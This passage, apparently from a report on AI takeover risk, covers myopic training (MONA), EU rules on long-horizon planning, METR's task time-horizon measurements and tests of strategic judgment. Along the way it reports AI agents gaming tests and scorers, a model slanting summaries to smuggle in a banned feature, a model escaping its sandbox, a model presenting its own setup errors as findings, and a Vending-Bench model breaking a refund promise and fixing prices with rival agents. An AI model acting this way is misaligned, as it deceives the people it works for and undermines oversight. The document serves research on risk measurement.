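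These results are good evidence that MONA removes one incentive to cheat. They are much weaker evidence about work that lasts for weeks, because both experiments with language models had only two steps. MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. A model that acquired a long-term goal elsewhere in its training could still act on it.

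The possibility that an AI could gain power quickly also limits how long each step can be. Farquhar and colleagues write that each step must be safely shorter than the time an agent would need to do unacceptable damage, but they don't know how short that would be for an AI far more capable than people.

### What short-sighted AI would cost

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so MONA would probably never teach an agent to play it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for plans that people can understand. They advise against using MONA on current systems because people can usually detect and fix cheating by those systems.

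Cohen has designed a stricter short-sighted agent. It works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about its reward until the door opens, so nothing it does to the outside world can increase that reward. He concedes that such an agent couldn't take part in the economy at high speed. Carlsmith similarly argues that many of the jobs people want to automate with AI need planning and an understanding of the world, and that leaving those jobs to people would reduce the danger but also much of the benefit.

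Firms could recover some of the benefit by chaining short tasks. A thousand agents could each work for an hour and leave notes for the next. If an overseer judges each hour's work by whether it seems sensible, this setup is close to MONA. But a firm earns its money from finished projects, so it would be tempted to reward each agent according to how the whole project turned out.

Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar with the loan applications. They based approval of each summary on the decision a separate, unchanging model made after reading it. The cheating came back because the first model learned to slant its summaries so that the second would use nationality without being told it. Each task must therefore not only be short but also have a reward that doesn't depend on the final result, and a ban on long-term planners would have to cover chains of agents as well as single agents.

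### How European rules treat long-horizon planning

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Overview* gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcement.

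The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among 14 model capabilities that it treats as potential sources of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Developers who sign the code must consider these sources when they identify risks, then analyse each risk, decide whether it is acceptable and take steps to keep it acceptable. These requirements are much milder than the ban that Cohen and colleagues want, and the list sets no planning horizon beyond which a model becomes unacceptable.

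Long-horizon planning is also not among the four risks the chapter singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The entry on loss of control mentions deception, self-improvement and power-seeking, but not planning. Power-seeking also appears in a separate list of tendencies, so the code distinguishes the inclination to seek power from the ability to do so.

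The code is less suited to gradual disempowerment. Under it, developers should consider concentration of power, economic security and interactions between AI systems, but each developer assesses its own models. All of them could reasonably judge their models acceptable while the models together displaced most human workers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that societies must manage much of this risk later, through how they adopt AI and whether they ensure that people's basic needs are met.

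## Reading measurements of how long a task AI can complete

The European code lists long-horizon planning as a source of risk, but nobody has a direct measure of how far ahead an AI system can plan. The usual substitute is the task time horizon, which the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced in March 2025 (Kwa, West et al., 2025). People arguing about how fast AI is advancing now routinely cite METR's chart of rising horizons, and readers often take it to show things that METR never measured.

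### How METR arrives at the figure

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes a task that takes about eight hours and involves writing custom programs for graphics chips to handle trade executions while preserving everything the existing software does.

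About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours give a task length of four hours. If too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR connects an AI model to a set of tools and lets it attempt the same tasks, usually six to eight times each. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then looks for the curve that best matches the results:

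chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and METR estimates h and s for each model. The slope, s, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−s). When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

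### A worked curve

Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6. For an eight-hour task, h/t is 5, and log₂ 5 is about 2.32. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.39, which the formula converts to about an 80 percent chance of success. For a 160-hour task, about a month of full-time work, h/t is one quarter and log₂ of that is −2. The chance of success is then about 23 percent.

| Human time for the task | Success with a slope of 0.6 | Success with a slope of 1.2 |
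|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 99.8% |
| 8 hours | 80% | 94% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 35% | 23% |
| 160 hours | 23% | 8% |

Both models in the table have the same headline horizon of 40 hours, but an employer would find them quite different. The model whose success rate falls more steeply with task length is much more dependable on a day's work and much less likely to complete a month's work. Its horizon at 80 percent success is about 18 hours, compared with about 8 hours for the other model.

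Even an 80 percent success rate is low for work that nobody will check. With a slope of 0.6, the 40-hour model would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had already reported that the best models could do some tasks that took experts hours, but could reliably complete only those that took a few minutes.

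### What the horizon leaves out

METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can run, and that agents typically finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

It also doesn't measure how far ahead the AI plans. A person might need forty hours for a job because it requires learning an unfamiliar programming language. A model that already knows the language might finish in a few steps, and its horizon would rise without any improvement in planning. METR reduces this problem by choosing tasks that people can't easily split into independent parts. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where every repair uncovers a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers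 the earlier repairs. Success on such tasks takes some planning and some execution coherence, but the horizon combines both with knowledge, and it gives no information about the system's goal time horizon.

METR's results also suggest that agents often fail for reasons other than losing track of a long task. If an agent's only weakness were a small, constant risk of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80 percent horizon of nearly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only a little over one hour, so it failed on short tasks more often than a constant risk would explain.

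Repeated attempts at the same task also indicate that much of the difference between success and failure lies in whether a model can do the particular task at all. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near its own time horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) looked at 26 AI models and found that in 83 percent of pairings of a model and a task, the attempts either all passed or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, the expected figure would have been about 60 percent.

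This makes retrying less useful than one would expect from the 50 percent figure. Three independent attempts, each with an even chance, would succeed at least once 87.5 percent of the time. But if the AI always fails a third of the tasks, always completes another third and has an even chance on the rest, three attempts succeed on only about 63 percent of tasks.

The human times also come from people new to the project. METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors, who may need two hours for something a colleague who knows the code could do much faster. A horizon of eight hours therefore does not mean a model can replace a day of an experienced employee's work.

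### The record so far

The March 2025 paper estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for the best models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but METR had successfully timed people on only five of those 31. The first five rows of this table come from that release. The last row is the estimate that Ajeya Cotra of METR gave in March 2026.

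| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

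The last interval is so wide, Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the collection. That left METR with few failures to help it distinguish a model with a 10-hour time horizon from one with a 50-hour horizon. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

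METR therefore needed harder tasks, and published an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes abilities that are also getting harder to measure. The new collection includes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old one, and judgment tasks, which nobody can check quickly or automatically. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon of the leading models now doubles about every 3.6 months.

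### Which doubling time to use

Reports of METR's work give several doubling times, and most of the differences come from the choice of starting date. These are METR's own figures from January 2026:

| Trend starting in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in a year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
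| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not run the oldest models on the new tasks, so the version 1.1 trend from 2019 uses earlier estimates for them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the original chart's doubling time as four months, although the 2025 paper gave seven. The two figures cover different periods. As the table shows, seven months is the doubling time for the whole period since 2019, and four is close to the doubling time since 2023.

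The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) reported in November amounts to tenfold growth in a year. This is much faster than the long-run trend but no faster than the 89 days that METR had already found for the period since 2024. Most of the acceleration from the original seven months to 3.6 happened before late 2026, though comparing the two figures alone might suggest that the pace suddenly doubled then. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on version 1.1, also put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown so far.

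Estimates of the doubling time from a single year are less dependable, because only a few models set new records in a year and one strong or weak release can change the result considerably. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR switched to version 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, although the models had not changed. Lower estimates for early models and higher estimates for later ones made the trend steeper.

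### How far the hours can move

The estimated time horizon for any one model is much less certain than the trend. Alexander Barry examined the reasons in a note for METR in March 2026, soon after METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The old method penalised steep slopes, and correcting this lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

Barry thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours, so a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. About 15 percent of the tasks are public, and a developer could have trained on them. Without those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects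 instead that Opus 4.6 is good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them contain.

The shape of the curve also means that a model can do better on the tasks and get a lower horizon. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by making the curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, and with no tasks above 30 hours, there is little data from long tasks to pull it down. Reasonable alternatives to METR's formula lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by as much as 35 percent, and some doubled the 80 percent horizons.

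The human task times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task estimated at 20 hours could therefore easily take 5 hours or 80. These errors do not simply cancel out, because the longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, though Barry could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent. With this correction and the public tasks excluded, METR's usual formula gives a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

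Other corrections raise horizons instead. METR's task lengths leave out people who tried and failed. If three programmers give up on a task and the fourth finishes in six hours, six hours understates how hard it is for a typical programmer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the usual difference between one person and another, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

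In the same reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, whichever method ErnestScribbler used. They are steadier than the horizons themselves because an error that scales every model's horizon equally doesn't change the ratio between models. If METR's times were all twice as long as they should be, a rise from 5 hours to 10 would be a rise from 2.5 to 5, which is still one doubling. Errors that grow with task length can change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. The published horizons would then be too low, especially for the newest models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

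### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Understanding AI calculated from such figures that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" (its quotation marks) than GPT-2 could. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount, as degrees Celsius do.

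Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data. They used item-response theory, the method behind many school examinations, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from the right and wrong answers. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, whose shape they estimated from the data.

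The curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 25-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than the next tenfold rise. The new method was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks not used to fit it, and it changed the horizon estimates most for GPT-4-era models.

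Despite this discovery, METR's chart is a good record of how much better one model is than another at these tasks, even where the hours and minutes on its axis are wrong. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's general ability score, suitably rescaled, instead of its horizon, the points nearly matched METR's. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

They do warn against assuming that the straight line continues past 30 hours, where their data end. If difficulty levels off again, say between one week and one month, a slightly better model could jump from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon. If difficulty rises steeply instead, real progress would barely lengthen the horizon. The leading models now have horizons of about a week, but the evidence for the straight line comes from shorter tasks.

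### Passes that should not count

An agent can also pass a test by cheating, for example by finding the expected answers or tampering with the program that scores its work. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and decide whether to change the score. Version 1.1 also repaired or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on.

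A few such decisions can change the result a lot when the tasks are near the model's horizon. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at tasks of about 40 hours and passes 12 of them, or 60 percent. With a slope of 0.6, this implies a horizon of about 64 hours. If reviewers decide that three of the passes were cheating, the success rate drops to 45 percent and the horizon halves to about 32 hours.

Counting a cheat as a failure is right for measuring how much useful work a model can do, but it discards some of the evidence about the risk of a takeover. An agent that notices how its work will be marked, finds a weakness and exploits it without breaking anything has carried out a plan, as OpenAI's model did when it escaped its sandbox. Anyone estimating takeover risk therefore needs the time horizon calculated both with and without the disallowed passes, and a description of what the agent did.

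### From the test to ordinary work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole. In other fields, it found that horizons showed similar exponential growth but started from very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models easily because answers can be checked automatically.

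*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's trend with figures released by OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. Naam estimated the horizon at 80 percent success to be about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times longer for the same models.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Naam inferred those longer horizons from the models' scores on a different index, and METR did not measure them. Employees also know their own code, so a job that takes one of them 16 minutes might take METR's contractors an hour or more. But the difference in background knowledge would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33, and METR's own results on messy tasks would lead us to expect a gap in this direction. METR's horizon is best treated as an upper estimate of what the same model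 can do in an ordinary workplace.

### A checklist for a new figure

When METR or anyone else announces a new horizon, these questions help decide how much it should change a reader's mind.

- At what success rate? With a slope of 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is only a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. An attacker who can try again unnoticed may need much less than 50 percent, while one who gets a single chance needs far more.
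- How long were the longest tasks, and how many were there? If the horizon is longer than nearly all of them, it comes mainly from the formula.
- Who supplied the human times? For the November 2026 tasks, the answer is mostly people making estimates, so an error of a factor of two or more in the hours would not be surprising.
- Did the older models attempt the same tasks? If not, part of the apparent progress may come from the new tasks. If they did, the new model can be clearly better even though the two confidence intervals overlap, because much of the uncertainty is about the tasks and affects both models alike.
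- When does the trend begin, and how many record-setting models does it include? A doubling time should be compared only with others that cover a similar period.
- How many passes did reviewers disallow, and what would the horizon be if they had let them stand?
- Did the agent have to revise its plan along the way, or did it already know the solution? Records of its attempts can show which.

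## Testing strategy and judgment, which the task measurements leave out

Even a perfectly measured task time horizon would mostly describe software work that a program can check. An AI that tried to take power would also need strategy. It would have to choose between vague aims, wait a long time for results and deal with people trying to stop it.

### How strategy differs from a long software task

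A programmer trying to make a program run faster knows what success means and can measure the speed after every change. If a change breaks something, the programmer can undo it in seconds. A company deciding whether to open shops in a new country has none of these advantages. Its directors may disagree about whether they want quick profits or a foothold for later, and they may not know for years whether they chose well. Rivals will cut their prices when the first shop opens. If the plan fails, the company won't get back the money it spent on leases.

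An AI trying to take over would mostly be in the company's position. It might wait months to learn whether an official had believed its lies, and one visible mistake could end the attempt. But some steps, such as breaking into a computer, give immediate feedback, so skill at software would still help.

METR's own researchers listed five systematic differences between their original tasks and real work, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* recounts. In the tasks, a program scores the agent's work. The agent doesn't have to deal with anyone else and seldom has to conserve resources. A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the agent's surroundings change little unless it changes them.

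In ordinary workplaces, people may not know at the start which task needs doing. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals can change during a project and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Lee expects these problems to matter more as AI moves on to tasks that take weeks or months. Employers struggle to judge people on such work, so researchers have no obvious human standard for judging AI.

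METR (2026) points out that most jobs that take people months also require collaboration, but all of its tasks were self-contained. An AI with a three-month horizon on those tasks might therefore be unable to do much of what an employee does in three months.

### METR's judgment tasks

In its November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, METR tested models' judgment on tasks that matter for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation measures an ability that matters and is hard to cheat on, and it may take months of use to find out whether a design does both. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments.

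Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring arguments.

Models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The two findings are compatible if a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to use.

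These grades are hard to turn into a trend. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from "clearly below" and "borderline above", and results come slowly because people have to read and grade every answer. Small samples also leave a lot of room for error. If graders rejected all 20 designs in a sample, the true share of useful designs could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

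The tasks test only part of what matters for estimating the risk of a takeover. They show whether a model can recognise good work when no program can check it, but they don't involve an opponent, and the model loses nothing permanently by giving a bad answer.

### AI on Epoch's own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. Epoch then ran a larger test, giving six models 11 tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It scored the results against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

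In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined jobs like data analysis than on open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart cluttered with far too much information. GPT-6 Astra set up a pilot experiment with a text limit so small that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

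Epoch repeated the test with six newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two named in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

A model that scores 65 percent may still rarely produce acceptable work, so the score doesn't show how close Epoch is to automating that work. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each one 65 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten about once in 74 attempts, but at 95 percent per item it will do so 60 percent of the time. Acceptable work could therefore stay rare for a long time and then become common fairly quickly. Epoch has already removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

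### What OpenAI found on its employees' tasks

OpenAI's researchers already give much of their work to coding agents, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the percentages in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from fitting METR's curve to those percentages, treating the tasks in each band as if they all took 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

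| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, which is fast but slower than the 3.6 months METR's tasks suggest. The 80 percent horizon hardly moved. The exact minutes are unreliable because each column is based on only two percentages, and the 80 percent figures extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two bands. But the calculation shows how people can disagree about how fast the same agents are improving. Naam uses the 80 percent horizon when arguing that the gap between OpenAI's real work and the forecasts is widening.

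Critics of Naam replied that some of the tasks may be impossible. This would affect the 80 percent horizon most. If 15 percent of the jobs that employees hand over can't be done as described, an agent that completes 90 percent of the others will succeed on only 76.5 percent of all the jobs. To reach 80 percent, it would have to complete about 94 percent of the jobs that can be done.

Newsroom America reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on tasks its employees set than on METR's original tasks, which are less difficult and easier to verify. People disagree about what the gap means. Lack of judgment is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI put the agents' success rate at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and only 25 percent for writing the software that runs finished models for users. The second task is programming, which is supposed to be what AI does best.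 The agents may not know enough about OpenAI's own systems, or code that millions of people depend on may have to meet a higher standard.

### Running a business for months

A business has to deal with suppliers and customers with their own aims, and it can run out of money. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each job was simple, but a run used more than 20 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The test was partly meant to measure how well AI can acquire capital, which many dangerous scenarios depend on.

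Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in bizarre loops from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the models' context windows filling up, so a larger context window alone would not have prevented them.

Anthropic had similar trouble in 2025 when it let a model run a small real shop in its office, as the policy researcher Helen Toner describes in a talk (Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*). The model sometimes told customers to send payments to an address it had made up, so it couldn't receive the money. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it began selling metal objects without looking up what they cost, and lost money on them. It once told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red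 tie.

Later models did much better. In *Vending-Bench 2*, models start with $500 and run the machine for a simulated year. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. It promised a customer a refund and didn't send it, and in a version with rival machines it arranged with the other agents to fix prices. This shows a model finding dishonest ways to make money over a long period. It doesn't show that the model had a goal of its own, because its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Several more capable models have come out since.

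### Long games and unfamiliar worlds

In the strategy game Slay the Spire, a player fights up through a tower and adds cards to a deck along the way. A card that wins an early fight may weaken the deck later, and the player can't take it back. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the base difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But the game's enemies follow set rules, while people defending themselves against an AI would study it and change their approach.

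Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and often betray each other, is a better test of that. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. But Meta built Cicero only for Diplomacy, with a separate planning component and training on human games. Its results show that AI can negotiate and plan against people under fixed rules, but not that a general model can do so in an unfamiliar situation.

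ARC-AGI-3 directly tests how a model handles unfamiliar situations. It puts the model in small game worlds without instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and the goal. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still put GPT-5.5 at 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 at 0.18 percent. GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

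That score came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapted setup and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Even the lower figures are far above the spring's scores of under 1 percent. They are strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat routines from their training.

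None of these tests combines everything that makes strategy hard:

| Test | Unclear goal | Slow feedback | Others who react | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original software tasks | No | No | No | Rarely |
| METR's judgment tasks | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Epoch's staff work | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Vending-Bench | No | Partly | Yes, in simulation | Yes |
| Slay the Spire | No | Partly | Only by set rules | Yes |
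| Diplomacy | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | No | No | Rarely |

Models have improved fastest on tasks that end in a clear score and that developers can run thousands of times. An unclear goal was no obstacle in ARC-AGI-3, where each action has an immediate effect. Models have improved more slowly on tasks that require judgment, which suggests that slow or disputed feedback is a harder problem than an unclear goal. Such feedback also makes training harder, because reinforcement learning needs a score.

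### How small errors add up

Long plans can also fail through ordinary slips. If each step succeeds with probability q, and any mistake ends the run, the chance of completing n steps is qⁿ. Half of all runs therefore last at least

n = ln(0.5) / ln(q)

steps. This is 69 steps if q is 99 percent and 693 if q is 99.9 percent. When q is close to 1, halving the chance of a mistake roughly doubles the number of steps. An improvement from 99 to 99.5 percent would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it would lengthen the typical run from 69 steps to 138.

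Sinha and colleagues (2025) drew attention to this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models both the plan and the knowledge needed to carry it out, so that the test measured execution separately from planning. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total as new words arrived. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than small models, even when the small models were almost perfect on a single turn.

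The models' accuracy also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't account for. Sinha and colleagues found that models were more likely to make a mistake when the preceding text contained their own mistakes. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering did. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's early results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord supposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then halves with every fixed increase in task length, as the amount of a radioactive substance halves over time:

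chance of success = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the task's length and h is the 50 percent time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of an hour, and its 99 percent horizon less than a minute.

Ord's formula fitted the agents of early 2025 fairly well but has done worse since. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent (quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo 2025). Given the 50 percent figure, the formula predicts 44 minutes for 80 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 fell even further short of its prediction. These models probably fail so many short tasks because they lack some particular skill that those tasks need. They also do better on very long tasks than the formula predicts from their results on short ones.

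### When agents can recover from mistakes

Both formulas treat a mistake as fatal, but people make mistakes all day and fix most of them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on a share e of its steps, and notices and repairs a share r of those mistakes in time. The chance that a step ends the run is then e(1 − r), and half of all runs last at least

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e(1 − r))

steps. With e at 1 percent and r at 90 percent, n is 693. Catching nine mistakes in ten lengthens the typical run as much as making a tenth as many.

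If the agent catches every mistake and can always undo it, mistakes only make the job take longer. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a 1,000-step job would take about 1,010 steps. If the agent couldn't recover from mistakes, almost no run would finish.

Software work is close to the favourable case, because tests reveal many mistakes and programmers keep old versions of their code. An agent may succeed there because of a high r that it would not have elsewhere. When GPT-6 Astra treated an effect of its own faulty setup as a discovery, no program flagged the error, and the model based its conclusions on it. In a long strategy, a mistake like that might go undetected for months.

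Other mistakes can't be repaired even if the agent notices them at once. If every step of a secret plan had a 1 percent chance of alerting someone able to stop it, half the attempts would be over by step 69, however good the agent was at fixing its code. A better strategist could look for a plan with fewer steps that risked detection, or one in which the people who noticed would be slow to act. Judgment can therefore partly make up for poor reliability, and an AI that improved at both would become more dangerous than we would expect from either improvement alone.

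Researchers may be able to predict some of this without month-long tests. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built short, inexpensive tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Results on a test of about ten steps also tracked results on tests that ran for hundreds of steps.

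High correlations are easier to get when newer models are better at nearly everything. Brown and colleagues' predictions also had large error bars. SWE-bench gives clear feedback, so the correlation may not hold for strategy. Brown and colleagues could test this by trying to predict which models will keep a simulated business solvent for a year.

### Signs that the gap is closing or stalling

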